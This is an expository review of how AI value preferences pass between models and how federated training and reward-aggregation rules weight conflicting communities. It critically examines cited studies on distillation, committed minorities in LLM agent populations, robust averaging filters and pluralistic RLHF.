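A widely copied model can act like a participant that never changes its position, influencing developers who never chose its values. *Inherited Weights* (2026) argues that a derived model gets its cultural defaults and distribution of opinions from the original's pretraining data, and that fine-tuning usually changes only a small part of the information in the parameters.

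Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to lean towards one group or the other. These teacher models then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including one of school mathematics problems. Smaller student models trained on those answers came to lean towards their teacher's group, even though none of the questions were about opinions. The direction was the same for all three test sets, all three ways of dividing the respondents and all three student models, two of which came from other model families.

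Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a preference by training the same model further on a mixture of answers from both groups, then measured which group the model agreed with. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, removed the preference when the mixture was roughly balanced, whatever the model's starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons and penalises departures from the starting model, left the model close to its original leaning. DPO brought a strongly one-sided model back to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers came from the opposing group.

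The training objectives may explain this. If half the comparisons favour each answer, the fitted rewards are equal and the optimal model under DPO is the reference model, including any preference it already has between the answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers has its optimum where both are equally likely, whichever model training started from. A community that uses DPO to train someone else's model on balanced comparisons can therefore preserve that model's preference without meaning to.

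A model can also retain an inherited preference that its answers no longer show. Liu and colleagues scaled down the changes from the last stage of training in models that had first learned Republican answers and then Democratic ones. In the models with two training stages, this switched 59% of the answers that had matched the Democratic majority to the Republican majority's answer.

Such transfer does not seem to require closely related models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang and Anand (2026) trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred a particular animal. The preference passed to students with different architectures, starting parameters and pretraining data, though its strength could change greatly when teacher and student swapped roles.

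Evidence from released models is less specific about values. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined twelve models that developers had made by further training two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. All twelve still gave responses measurably closer to R1's than the original base models did. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, found that a teacher already tuned on human preferences produced better students, and that the gain lasted through the students' own preference tuning. Neither finding shows that the students share their teachers' values. The experiments on values used teachers with deliberately strong leanings, so they are better evidence that preferences can pass to a student than of how much passes in ordinary use.

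### How many it takes to tip a group

When participants repeatedly average their positions with those of others, and one participant never changes, everyone who listens to that participant eventually adopts its position, however many they are. People who follow the majority of their partners can ignore a lone dissenter, so a minority that refuses to change (a "committed minority") must reach a certain size (a "critical mass") before it can convert the rest.

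Researchers usually use the naming game to test how participants that never change their position affect a group. Two players meet, each proposes a name for something, and both gain if the names match. They then meet other partners, until the whole group uses the same name. Centola, Becker and colleagues ran this game with ten online groups of 20 to 30 people and added members who always used a different name. In results published in 2018, they estimated that such members must make up about 25% of a group to change the name it uses.

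Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the test with language models. Most of their populations had 24 agents, all running the same model, and each agent could see its last five interactions. After a population had agreed on one of two letters, the researchers introduced committed agents, which always used the other. The critical mass ranged from 2%, in a population of 48 Llama-3-70B agents, to 67% with the older Llama-2-70b. It was larger when the established letter was the one the population tended to settle on anyway. Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned the less favored letter even without committed agents.

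Position in the network matters as well. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents choosing between pairs of words such as "young" and "old", using response probabilities taken from four older language models. In the network with the most unequal numbers of links, the median critical mass was:

| Where the committed agents were | Median share needed |
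|---|---|
| At the best-connected points | 3% |
| At random points | 16% |
| At the least-connected points | 35% |

The order was the same for every model and word pair, but the number of committed agents needed ranged from fewer than 33 in 10,000 to nearly the whole population. An average threshold is therefore a poor guide to any particular system.

Agents can also prevail without holding a fixed position. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed different models in one naming game and found that the stronger model's choice took over. It attributes this to larger models sticking more firmly to whichever choice most of their remembered interactions favour.

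The players in these games have little reason to care which name wins, as long as everyone uses the same one. Communities that disagree about values do care, and may resist changing for much longer. Estimates from outside the laboratory also differ widely. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership and as little as 0.3% for some changes in language and society.

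A second committed group can also protect the established choice. In the simulations in *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks*, a committed minority could tip a population quickly only if the group committed to the opposite opinion was below a critical size. When the opposing group was larger, adding members to the minority shifted opinion only gradually. A community can defend its position by keeping enough members who never update, but the population then cannot reach full agreement.

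## How a central server weights the communities it averages

In the networks above, each participant divided its own attention. In federated averaging, the server sets the weights pᵢ that multiply the communities' changes Δᵢ, usually in proportion to dataset size. A community's effective weight depends on this nominal weight and also on how often its changes arrive and how large they are.

### Local steps act as a weight

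Communities train for a number of steps between averages, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, worked out what happens when that number differs. Suppose that community i wants a single parameter x to equal eᵢ and has the loss ½(x − eᵢ)². One step at a small learning rate η moves x by η(eᵢ − x), so τᵢ steps move it by about τᵢη(eᵢ − x). The shared model stops moving when the weighted changes cancel out:

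Σ pᵢτᵢ(eᵢ − x) = 0

The solution is x = Σ wᵢeᵢ, where

wᵢ = pᵢτᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼτⱼ

The effective weight is therefore proportional to the nominal weight times the number of local steps. Wang and colleagues prove that the same weights apply to more general losses when clients take plain gradient steps. They call the result objective inconsistency, since the server is supposed to minimise one combination of the communities' losses but ends up minimising another, however many rounds the training runs.

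If three communities have equal nominal weights but run 10, 2 and 2 steps, their effective weights are 10/14, 2/14 and 2/14, or about 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. Suppose the first community prefers X to Y in 90% of comparisons and the other two prefer Y in 90%. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the shared model's predicted probability that X beats Y settles at the weighted average of the rates at which the communities prefer X. That average would be 37% with equal weights, but it is 67% with the effective weights. The first community outweighs the other two because its computer ran more steps.

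Clients often take unequal numbers of steps because the server has each one make a fixed number of passes through its own data. A client with ten times as much data then takes ten times as many steps. If the server also weights clients by data size, size counts twice, so a community with 1,000 comparisons has a hundred times the effective weight of one with 100. If they are the only two communities, the larger has 99% of the total.

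The learning rate and the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into steps, also matter. A client that doubles its learning rate sends a change about twice as large. Applied to the same three communities, Wang and colleagues' formulas for several ways of training give these weights:

| Local training | Community running 10 steps | Each community running 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 71% | 14% |
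| Learning rate falls by a tenth at each step | 63% | 18% |
| Learning rate halves at each step | 40% | 30% |
| Momentum of 0.9, restarted each round | 88% | 6% |

A falling learning rate makes later steps contribute less. Momentum carries part of each step into the next, so the steps grow over a long run and the gap widens.

### Dividing by the number of steps

Wang and colleagues' fix, called normalised averaging or FedNova, divides each community's change by the number of steps that produced it before averaging. The server then multiplies the average by a common number of steps (4⅔ in the example) so that training doesn't slow down. For other optimisers, the method replaces the number of steps in the division with a total that reflects how much each step counted.

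They tested this on an image dataset split unevenly among 16 clients, which ran between 16 and 408 steps per round. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 66.3% with plain steps and from 65.3% to 73.3% with momentum. Because images have correct labels, these gains show only that the repair brings training closer to the server's chosen objective, not that the objective was fair.

A simpler option is to give every client the same number of steps, though fast clients then have to wait for slow ones. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of users with opposed tastes, each selected client ran 30 training iterations per round.

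Normalised averaging restores the nominal weights, so any advantage from a larger dataset remains. It also doesn't correct for how strong each community's preferences are. When the shared model is undecided between X and Y, a community that prefers X in 90% of comparisons changes the model four times as much as one that prefers Y in 60%. A client that multiplies its change by ten before sending it gets ten times the weight.

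Wang and colleagues' theory does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which developers commonly use for language models, and they left these for later work. Adam rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the strength of a preference may matter less, while the number of steps and the learning rate probably still matter.

Recent work on language models sometimes gives more weight to participants that do more work. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a system in which separate groups of chips, called learners, train copies of one model on text. When a server merges the copies, it weights each learner by

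tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

A learner that processes twice as many tokens (words or parts of words) in the same number of steps counts four times as much. The server waits for only a minimum number of learners and leaves any late ones out of that merge. This makes sense when one company owns all the chips and wants to avoid delays. Among communities with different values, the same rule would favour those with the best hardware.

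### Who turns up

A community that is offline when the server averages updates contributes nothing to that round. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that deadlines for sending updates bias a model towards faster clients. The problem is worse with language models because, according to *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2026), fine-tuning them takes so much computing that clients with few resources may not finish in time.

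Rahimi and Kalogerias (2025), in *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging*, calculate the weights that result when a server simply averages whatever arrives. If a set S of clients turns up with probability q(S), then client i has the weight

Σ q(S) / |S|

where the sum runs over the sets that include i, and |S| is the number of clients in the set. Suppose that one community is always online and two others are each online half the time, independently. There are four equally likely cases. The first community is alone in one of them, shares the round with one other in two, and shares it with both in the last:

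¼ × (1 + ½ + ½ + ⅓) = 0.58

The other two get 0.21 each. The first community accounts for half of all appearances, but its weight is more than one half because it is sometimes the only community in a round. With the preferences from the earlier example, it would again outweigh the other two.

Rahimi and Kalogerias treat this availability-weighted goal as the problem that federated averaging naturally solves. They find that plain averaging does better than a version that weights clients by their participation, but they judge both by that goal, so the comparison doesn't show that rarely available clients do well. In *FedeRage* (2026), three clients take part with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05, so the formula gives each of the rarer two about 4.5% of the weight instead of an equal 20%. The study found that the shared model favoured the frequent clients and fitted the rare ones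 poorly.

Steps and participation multiply. Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling*, study a server that divides by a fixed number of clients, however many updates get through. The effective weight is then proportional to

nominal weight × chance that the update arrives × local steps

If updates from the community running 10 steps always reach the server and updates from the two running 2 steps reach it half the time, the weights are 83%, 8% and 8%. The two effects can also cancel. A community that runs 10 steps and reaches the server one time in five counts as much as one that runs 2 steps and always reaches it. Normalised averaging corrects only for the number of steps.

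Weng and colleagues correct for clients' advantages by selecting clients in inverse proportion to them. In this example, the server would make under 5% of its selections from the first community and 48% from each of the others. In simulations with images, where steps and connections varied over time, this improved accuracy by 4 to 36 percentage points over six other methods. For this, the server has to know how reliable each connection is and how many steps each client runs.

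*Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) drops the first of these requirements. Its method, FedSWE, helps a returning client make up for the rounds it missed, and smooths the shared model over time. The smoothing matters because the correction for missed rounds can be too large. Weng and colleagues found that this made an earlier method, FedAU, unstable when clients returned after several failures in a row. FedSWE also lets clients disappear for a while, as they might at night in their time zone, but every client must take part often enough within some fixed number of rounds, and no reweighting can represent a community that never takes part.

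Xiang and colleagues also tested ordinary federated averaging on an image task with a hundred clients. Accuracy fell by more than ten points when the clients' availability fluctuated more sharply. All the clients had the same chance of being online, so the loss did not come from favouring some over others. The sharper fluctuation also cut average availability from 9% to 5%. *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (2026) found that having fewer participants can do harm on its own, even when the server picks clients uniformly at random.

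Giving every client an equal chance of selection doesn't give every group equal weight either. Kim and colleagues repeated their simulation with groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, picking five clients at random each round. After 200 rounds, the shared reward model ranked 98% of held-out pairs correctly for one of the large groups but only about 10% for one of the small ones. Selecting one client from each group and a fifth at random removed most of the large groups' advantage, but lowered average accuracy from 62% to 55% because the opposed tastes again largely cancelled out. The resulting model was mainly useful as a starting point that each client then tuned for itself.

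### Filters that mistake disagreement for error

A plain average has no protection against a faulty or hostile client, since one very large update can move the model anywhere. Several rules limit the damage from Byzantine clients, which are clients that may send any update. The median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.

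These rules measure how far an update is from the others but don't account for the reason. The table shows two cases with a single parameter. In the first, four communities send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a fifth sends −2. In the second, four communities send 1 and three send −1. The assumed number of faulty clients is one in the first case and two in the second.

| Rule | One dissenter in five | Three dissenters in seven |
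|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Krum | 1.1 | 1 |
| Average after shrinking larger updates to size 1 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

In the first case, the median would be the same if the fifth community sent −2,000. That is useful if its software is broken, but it also means an honest community can't make a strong objection count for more than a weak one. In the second case, the median and Krum ignore 43% of the communities. The effect builds up over many rounds. If four communities prefer X in 90% of comparisons and three prefer Y in 90%, a plain average leads the model to predict that X wins 56% of the time, while the median leads it to predict 90%, the same rate as in the majority communities.

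Researchers noticed the problem years ago in image classification. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, and no clients were faulty. When clients held different data, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned only the two or three most common digits. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proved that such rules can miss the best solution even in simple problems, with any number of clients, even if none are faulty.

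Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, looked for the same effect in small groups of real hospitals. In a heart-disease dataset from four hospitals, a Swiss one supplied 6% of the patients and sent the most unusual updates. With no attacker present, the median gave it about 12% of the total influence. That is 49% of an equal share among hospitals but twice its share of the patients, so whether it got too little influence depends on whether hospitals or patients should count equally. The median also raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%, so discounting an unusual participant doesn't always leave someone worse off.

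The filters can also reduce a large participant's influence. In a dataset of skin images from six centres, the largest centre held 53% of the images but sent unusual updates, and the median cut its influence to about 8%. When Malkani weighted the median by data size, that centre had all the influence, because a weighted median always equals the update of any participant with more than half the weight. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was then 43%, compared with 74% under a weighted average. The five smaller centres would have lost almost nothing by leaving. A filter weighted this way also gives no protection if the dominant centre is the faulty one. These tests used simple models and diagnoses, so they show who loses influence but not how the filters would affect preferences.

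More recent work still has no general way to tell error from disagreement. *ProDiGy* (2025) notes that large differences in data can look like an attack. *LEAN* (2026), on federated fine-tuning, calls the median, the trimmed mean and Krum brittle when clients have legitimately different data, and avoids the issue by assuming that everyone is honest. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model has a high loss on both rare and wrongly labelled data. Giving high-loss clients more weight therefore amplifies errors, and giving them less neglects rare cases.

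Wu and colleagues add a second measure that doesn't use the labels: how clearly the model separates a client's examples into groups. Clear separation with a high loss suggests wrong labels. This test would probably fail for preferences, because a model may distinguish humorous answers from serious ones well and still have a high loss on a community that likes the opposite of what the model predicts. FedPCA would treat that community's judgements as mistakes, and either drop them or replace many of them with the model's confident predictions.

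Other methods reduce the harm without identifying honest clients. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server averages updates in small random groups before applying the filter. This mixes unusual updates with ordinary ones, so the filter is less likely to reject them. But a single faulty client can corrupt its bucket's average, and Malkani notes that groups of four to six hospitals are often too small to divide.

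Centred clipping shrinks any update that lies too far from a reference point, but keeps its direction. The last row of the table shows a simple version, and dissenters keep some influence under both. In the digit test, clipping matched plain averaging. Malkani recommends the unweighted form, since it scored at most 0.2 points lower than an unweighted average on two of his datasets and 2.5 points higher on the third. Clipping also limits how much weight a client can gain by inflating its updates.

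### One community, several clients

A community can register as several clients, perhaps because it has several offices or because it wants more influence. Suppose that three communities have equal amounts of data and one of them splits into two equal clients. With plain gradient steps, its combined weight depends on how the server counts:

| Nominal weight | Local training | Weight before | Weight after |
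|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each client | Same number of steps | 33% | 50% |
| Equal for each client | Same number of passes through the data | 33% | 33% |
| By data size | Same number of steps | 33% | 33% |
| By data size | Same number of passes through the data | 33% | 20% |

In the last row, data size counts twice, so two half-sized clients each have a quarter of the original weight.

Splitting into several clients can change the result more when the server uses a filter that counts clients. If two communities send 1 and a third sends −1, the median is 1. If the third registers as three clients, they outnumber the others and the median becomes −1. Karimireddy and colleagues tested something similar by having 5 of 25 clients copy one honest client's updates. When clients held different data, plain averaging reached 92.7% accuracy, but the median fell to 64.3% and Krum to 37.3%. The server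 can't filter out the copies because each is identical to an honest update.

Weighting by data size removes the gain from splitting if everyone runs the same number of steps, but it gives clients a reason to overstate how much data they have. Malkani's study assumes that hospitals report this truthfully. Kim and colleagues' method also guards against splitting. It groups clients by which of several trial models fits their data best, averages within each group and gives every group equal weight. Clients split off from one community would probably land in the same group and gain nothing. Clients from separate communities that happen to agree would probably share a group too, and together they would count no more than a single community with unusual tastes.

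## How rewards from conflicting groups are combined into one

Instead of averaging parameters, a server can collect the communities' comparisons, or the rewards they give to particular responses, and train one model on the combination. The number of local steps then no longer affects the result, but the formula for combining the communities' opinions affects it strongly. Developers who simply put all the comparisons into one dataset also use such a formula, usually without having chosen it.

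### Pooled comparisons

A standard reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Suppose that 60% of the comparisons come from a community that ranks three responses A, B, C, and 40% come from one that ranks them B, C, A. B gets the highest reward because it has the best average chance of beating a rival, although a majority prefers A to each of the others:

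| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The result follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. Training raises a response's reward if the response wins more comparisons than the current rewards predict, and lowers it if the response wins fewer. If every pair appears equally often, training stops when the two totals match for each response a:

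Σ P(a beats b) = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Both sums run over all rivals b. The right-hand side increases with r(a), so the response with the most wins gets the highest reward. In the example, the fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. These imply that B beats A 58% of the time, but in the data it does so only 40% of the time. The model ranks A and B in the wrong order because B beats C so often that its reward rises above A's.

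The assumption that every pair appears equally often is easy to break, and the winner can change as a result. When pairs are equally frequent, A wins only if the community that favours it supplies more than two thirds of the comparisons. But if people compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either of the other pairs, A gets the highest reward. Whoever selects the pairs can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's preferences.

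The Borda count also barely reflects how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, although the few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. A rule that added up the benefits would keep the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such a total from comparisons that show only which response each person prefers. They also warn that adding up benefits can give most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences.

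One study tested pooling on a public dataset from Anthropic in which people judged which response was more helpful in half the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. Reward models trained on this data then scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both.

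Their remedy is a model that estimates a range of possible rewards for each response, which is wide when people disagree about the response. Judging each response by the bottom of its range reduced harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version, without making the model worse at recognising helpful answers. This gives some protection to people who strongly object to a response, even when the dataset doesn't identify them.

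Pooling can also produce a reward model that suits almost nobody. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) created three groups of 20 artificial raters. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed answers, and one technical, formal answers. Raters followed their group's preference in 80–85% of judgements. One reward model trained on everyone's comparisons predicted 46.9% of held-out judgements correctly, no better than chance. When the researchers sorted the raters into three clusters by the answers they preferred and fitted a separate reward model to each, accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

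The three groups had 20 raters each, so none was a majority, although Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the single model's failure to a majority dominating two minorities. The simulation is better evidence that opposed tastes make a shared reward model worse, which Kim and colleagues also found with forty simulated users. The study used 971 comparisons and kept a quarter of the raters for testing, so each group's score depends on only about 80 judgements. The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance, but the narrower gap might be due to chance. The reward models were simple regressions, and the researchers did not use them to train a language model.

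### From the minimum to the maximum

If the communities report their rewards separately, the server can choose how to combine them. Suppose two communities score two responses from 0 to 1. They give a divisive response 0.9 and 0.1, and a compromise 0.5 and 0.4. The divisive response scores higher if the server takes the mean (0.5 to 0.45) or the maximum (0.9 to 0.5), which counts only the more satisfied community. The compromise scores higher if the server takes the minimum (0.4 to 0.1), which counts only the less satisfied one.

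Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, treat all three as members of one family, controlled by a number α:

pooled reward = (1/α) × log((1/N) Σ e^(αrᵢ))

where N is the number of communities. At α = 0 the formula becomes the mean. As α falls it approaches the minimum, and as α rises it approaches the maximum.

| Pooling rule | Divisive response (0.9, 0.1) | Compromise (0.5, 0.4) |
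|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | **0.40** |
| α = −10 | 0.17 | **0.44** |
| α = −1 | 0.42 | **0.45** |
| Mean (α = 0) | **0.50** | 0.45 |
| α = 1 | **0.58** | 0.45 |
| Maximum | **0.90** | 0.50 |

The choice switches at an α of about −0.64. In this family, a community's effective weight depends on the response as well as on α. Community i's weight is the rate at which the pooled reward changes with its reward rᵢ, which equals e^(αrᵢ) divided by the sum of these terms over all communities. At α = −1, the community that dislikes the divisive response has 69% of the weight when the server scores that response and 52% when it scores the compromise. At α = −10, that community has over 99.9% of the weight for the divisive response.

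The rules also differ in how the number of communities affects the result. A community that splits in two doubles its weight under the mean, but not under the minimum or the maximum. Those two rules also don't distinguish one dissatisfied community from fifty, and they give a community of ten people the same power as one of ten million.

### Raising the lowest reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) identifies the groups from the preference comparisons and learns a separate reward model for each. It then trains the language model to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible.

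They argue for this with a proof that one shared reward, which averages the groups' preferences, must serve some of them badly. Compared with a model trained for it alone, a group loses at least an amount proportional to

distinctiveness × (1 − share of the data) / β²

where distinctiveness measures how unusual the group's preferences are and β is the temperature. All else being equal, a group that supplies 10% of the data has a minimum loss nine times as large as an equally distinctive group that supplies 90%. Halving the temperature makes the minimum loss four times as large.

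Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate the problem with film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews of any length, while the minority wanted short reviews, whether positive or not. A language model trained on one shared reward wrote very positive text and ignored length. Since a review can be both short and positive, the model could have satisfied the minority at no loss to the majority.

MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' average rewards, which can give a different result from taking the minimum reward for each response. Suppose one response has rewards of 1 and 0 for two groups, another has 0 and 1, and a third has 0.4 for both. A server that takes the minimum for each response always chooses the third. A model that alternates between the other two gives both groups an average of 0.5. MaxMin-RLHF can find this mixture, although each response then gives one group a reward of 0.

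Both versions accept any loss to better-served groups in return for the smallest gain to the worst-served one. For example, they rank a reward of 0.41 for every group above 0.4 for one group and 1 for all the others. This may be reasonable if the lowest reward reflects real harm to a group, but it's harder to defend if that group is merely difficult to please.

### Reasons to misreport

All these rules can reward dishonesty. In the example with pooled comparisons, supporters of A can defeat B by pretending to prefer C to B. If just over a third of them do so, B's average falls below 60% and A wins.

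Under the mean, a community gains by exaggerating the gaps between its rewards, as it does when communities in a network rescale them. The community that prefers the compromise can report 0 for the other response and 1 for the compromise, instead of 0.1 and 0.4, which raises the compromise's mean to 0.75. If the other community then reports 1 for its preferred response and 0 for the compromise, the two responses tie. Once every community exaggerates as far as the scale allows, the mean depends only on how many communities favour each response, although it was meant to reflect how strongly they favour it.

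A community gains under the maximum by giving its favourite the highest possible score, and under the minimum by reporting low rewards. Suppose the server can also choose a third response, which the two communities score 0.2 and 0.6. If both report honestly, the server chooses the compromise, whose lowest reward is 0.4. If the community that prefers the third response lowers all its rewards by 0.3, the compromise's lowest reward falls to 0.1 and the third response wins with 0.2. Such a shift could also happen by accident, because comparisons don't fix the overall level of a community's rewards. Adding a constant to one community's rewards doesn't affect which response the mean selects, but it can change which one the minimum selects.

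Park and colleagues give an example in which people report how strongly they favour each of two answers. One person favours the first answer by 60% to 40%, and everyone else favours the second by 80% to 20%. Their version of the minimum takes the lowest figure for each answer, 20% and 40%, and rescales them to one third and two thirds. If the lone dissenter instead claims to favour the first answer by 87% to 13%, the result becomes about 60% to 40%, which is what that person wanted, no matter how many people favour the second answer.

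Park and colleagues propose charging people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. In the earlier example of the divisive response and the compromise, averaging honest reports selects the divisive response. If the community that prefers the compromise exaggerates to get it, the other community's reward falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the exaggerating community is charged 0.4. It gains only 0.3, so exaggerating leaves it worse off. Park and colleagues prove that, with suitable charges, reporting honestly is each person's best choice whatever others report. They suggest that a government could collect the charges as a tax, or that an AI company could adjust what it pays its raters. Communities would have to agree how much money a given change in reward is worth.

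Without payments to encourage honesty, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain this way. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a recent method for maximising average reward is strategyproof. With the latter, one person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature of responses that matters to nobody.

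A proof based on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory shows that, with k participants, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward. Under that theorem, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two options fixed in advance. With three communities, a rule that always follows one of them may leave the other two with nothing, and so achieve only a third of the best possible average.

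This is a worst case, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by restricting the problem. They represent each participant's reward as weights on features of a response and take the median weight for each feature. A participant whose weight is already above the median gains nothing by claiming a higher one. The method also cautiously allows for estimation errors, so it is only approximately strategyproof.

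The median gives a strong objection no more weight than a mild one, as it does when a server uses it to filter updates. The guarantee also requires a model that can adjust each feature independently of the others. Its bound on the loss of average reward shrinks as the number of participants grows, so the guarantee is much weaker for three communities than for thousands of individual raters.

### Weights that follow past scores

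Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared the mean, minimum and maximum with an adaptive rule, which is meant to help badly served communities without ignoring the rest. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and 2,554 survey questions that the Pew Research Center had asked in many countries. For each question, the model either predicted how a typical group would divide among the answers or ranked the answers by popularity.

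Each country's reward came from PluralLLM, a small predictor that the clients had trained together by federated averaging and that then stayed fixed. Given a few of a country's survey results, PluralLLM predicts how that country would answer another question. The reward measures how closely the language model's answer matches this prediction.

The server keeps a record hᵢ of how well the model has matched each country so far and calculates

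αᵢ = e^((1 − hᵢ)/0.1) ÷ total

so that the αᵢ sum to one. Three communities with past scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 get 9%, 24% and 67%. The server uses these figures in a variant of Park and colleagues' formula, with a different α for each community:

pooled reward = log((1/N) Σ e^(αᵢrᵢ))

The server departs from the plain mean only while the communities' rewards are unequal. The researchers measure equality with a fairness index, which is 1 when every community gets the same reward and falls as the rewards spread out relative to their average. When the index is 0.9 or above, the server returns to the plain mean.

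With this threshold, the adaptive rule had little effect. In the prediction task, the model already had fairness indices of 0.98 and 0.97 on two of the three distance-based measures before reward training began. The adaptive rule and the mean therefore often have identical results in the paper's table. As printed, two of the reward formulas are distances, which are lower for a better match, so taking the minimum would select the best-served country instead of the worst-served one.

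In the ranking task the index started lower, so the adaptive rule had more chance to act. These are the results when both the reward and the score measured how many answers the model put in the right position, with more credit for the top places:

| Pooling rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Adaptive | **0.95** | **0.61** | 0.45 |
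| Mean | 0.92 | 0.58 | **0.47** |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Srewa and colleagues write that the worst-served country scored 0.61 under the adaptive rule, but in their table 0.61 is the average over countries. The worst-served country scored slightly higher under the mean than under the adaptive rule, and lowest under the minimum, which was supposed to protect it. The differences are small, and the paper gives one figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

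### APPA's larger test

In APPA, their 2026 version, Srewa and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.99, so the adaptive weights stay active longer. They also smoothed each community's record by combining 80% of the previous record with 20% of the latest rewards. They tested three models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, on the international survey and on OpinionQA, which groups Americans by characteristics such as income, religion and party.

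They report that APPA improved worst-group alignment by up to 28% over averaging. That figure matches only one of their results, for Gemma-2-2B ranking answers on the international survey. The table gives worst-group alignment in all six ranking tests:

| Survey and model | Before reward training | Mean | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | **0.461** |
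| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | **0.487** |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | **0.429** |
| American groups, Gemma-2-2B | **0.318** | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| American groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | **0.294** | 0.285 |
| American groups, Qwen3-0.6B | **0.239** | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The 28% looks more impressive than it is because supervised fine-tuning had lowered the score before reward training began. The original Gemma-2-2B scored 0.434 for its worst-served country. Fine-tuning on the most common answer to each question reduced this to 0.329, and reward training with the mean recovered only part of the loss. APPA reached 0.461, which is 6% better than the original model. Among the American groups, APPA always beat the mean, but for two of the three models the worst-served group scored slightly higher before reward training.

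APPA was more consistent at predicting how countries divide among the answers. It had the highest average and worst-group alignment for all three models. For the worst-served country, it beat the mean by about 4% with Gemma and Llama and 15% with Qwen. With the American groups, the advantage was about 2% for Gemma and Llama.

The exception was Qwen3-0.6B on OpinionQA, where the minimum rule had a better average score than APPA (0.823 against 0.780) and a better fairness index. Srewa and colleagues suggest that the model was too small to respond well to the adaptive weights. But it did respond to them on the international survey, so size can't be the whole explanation.

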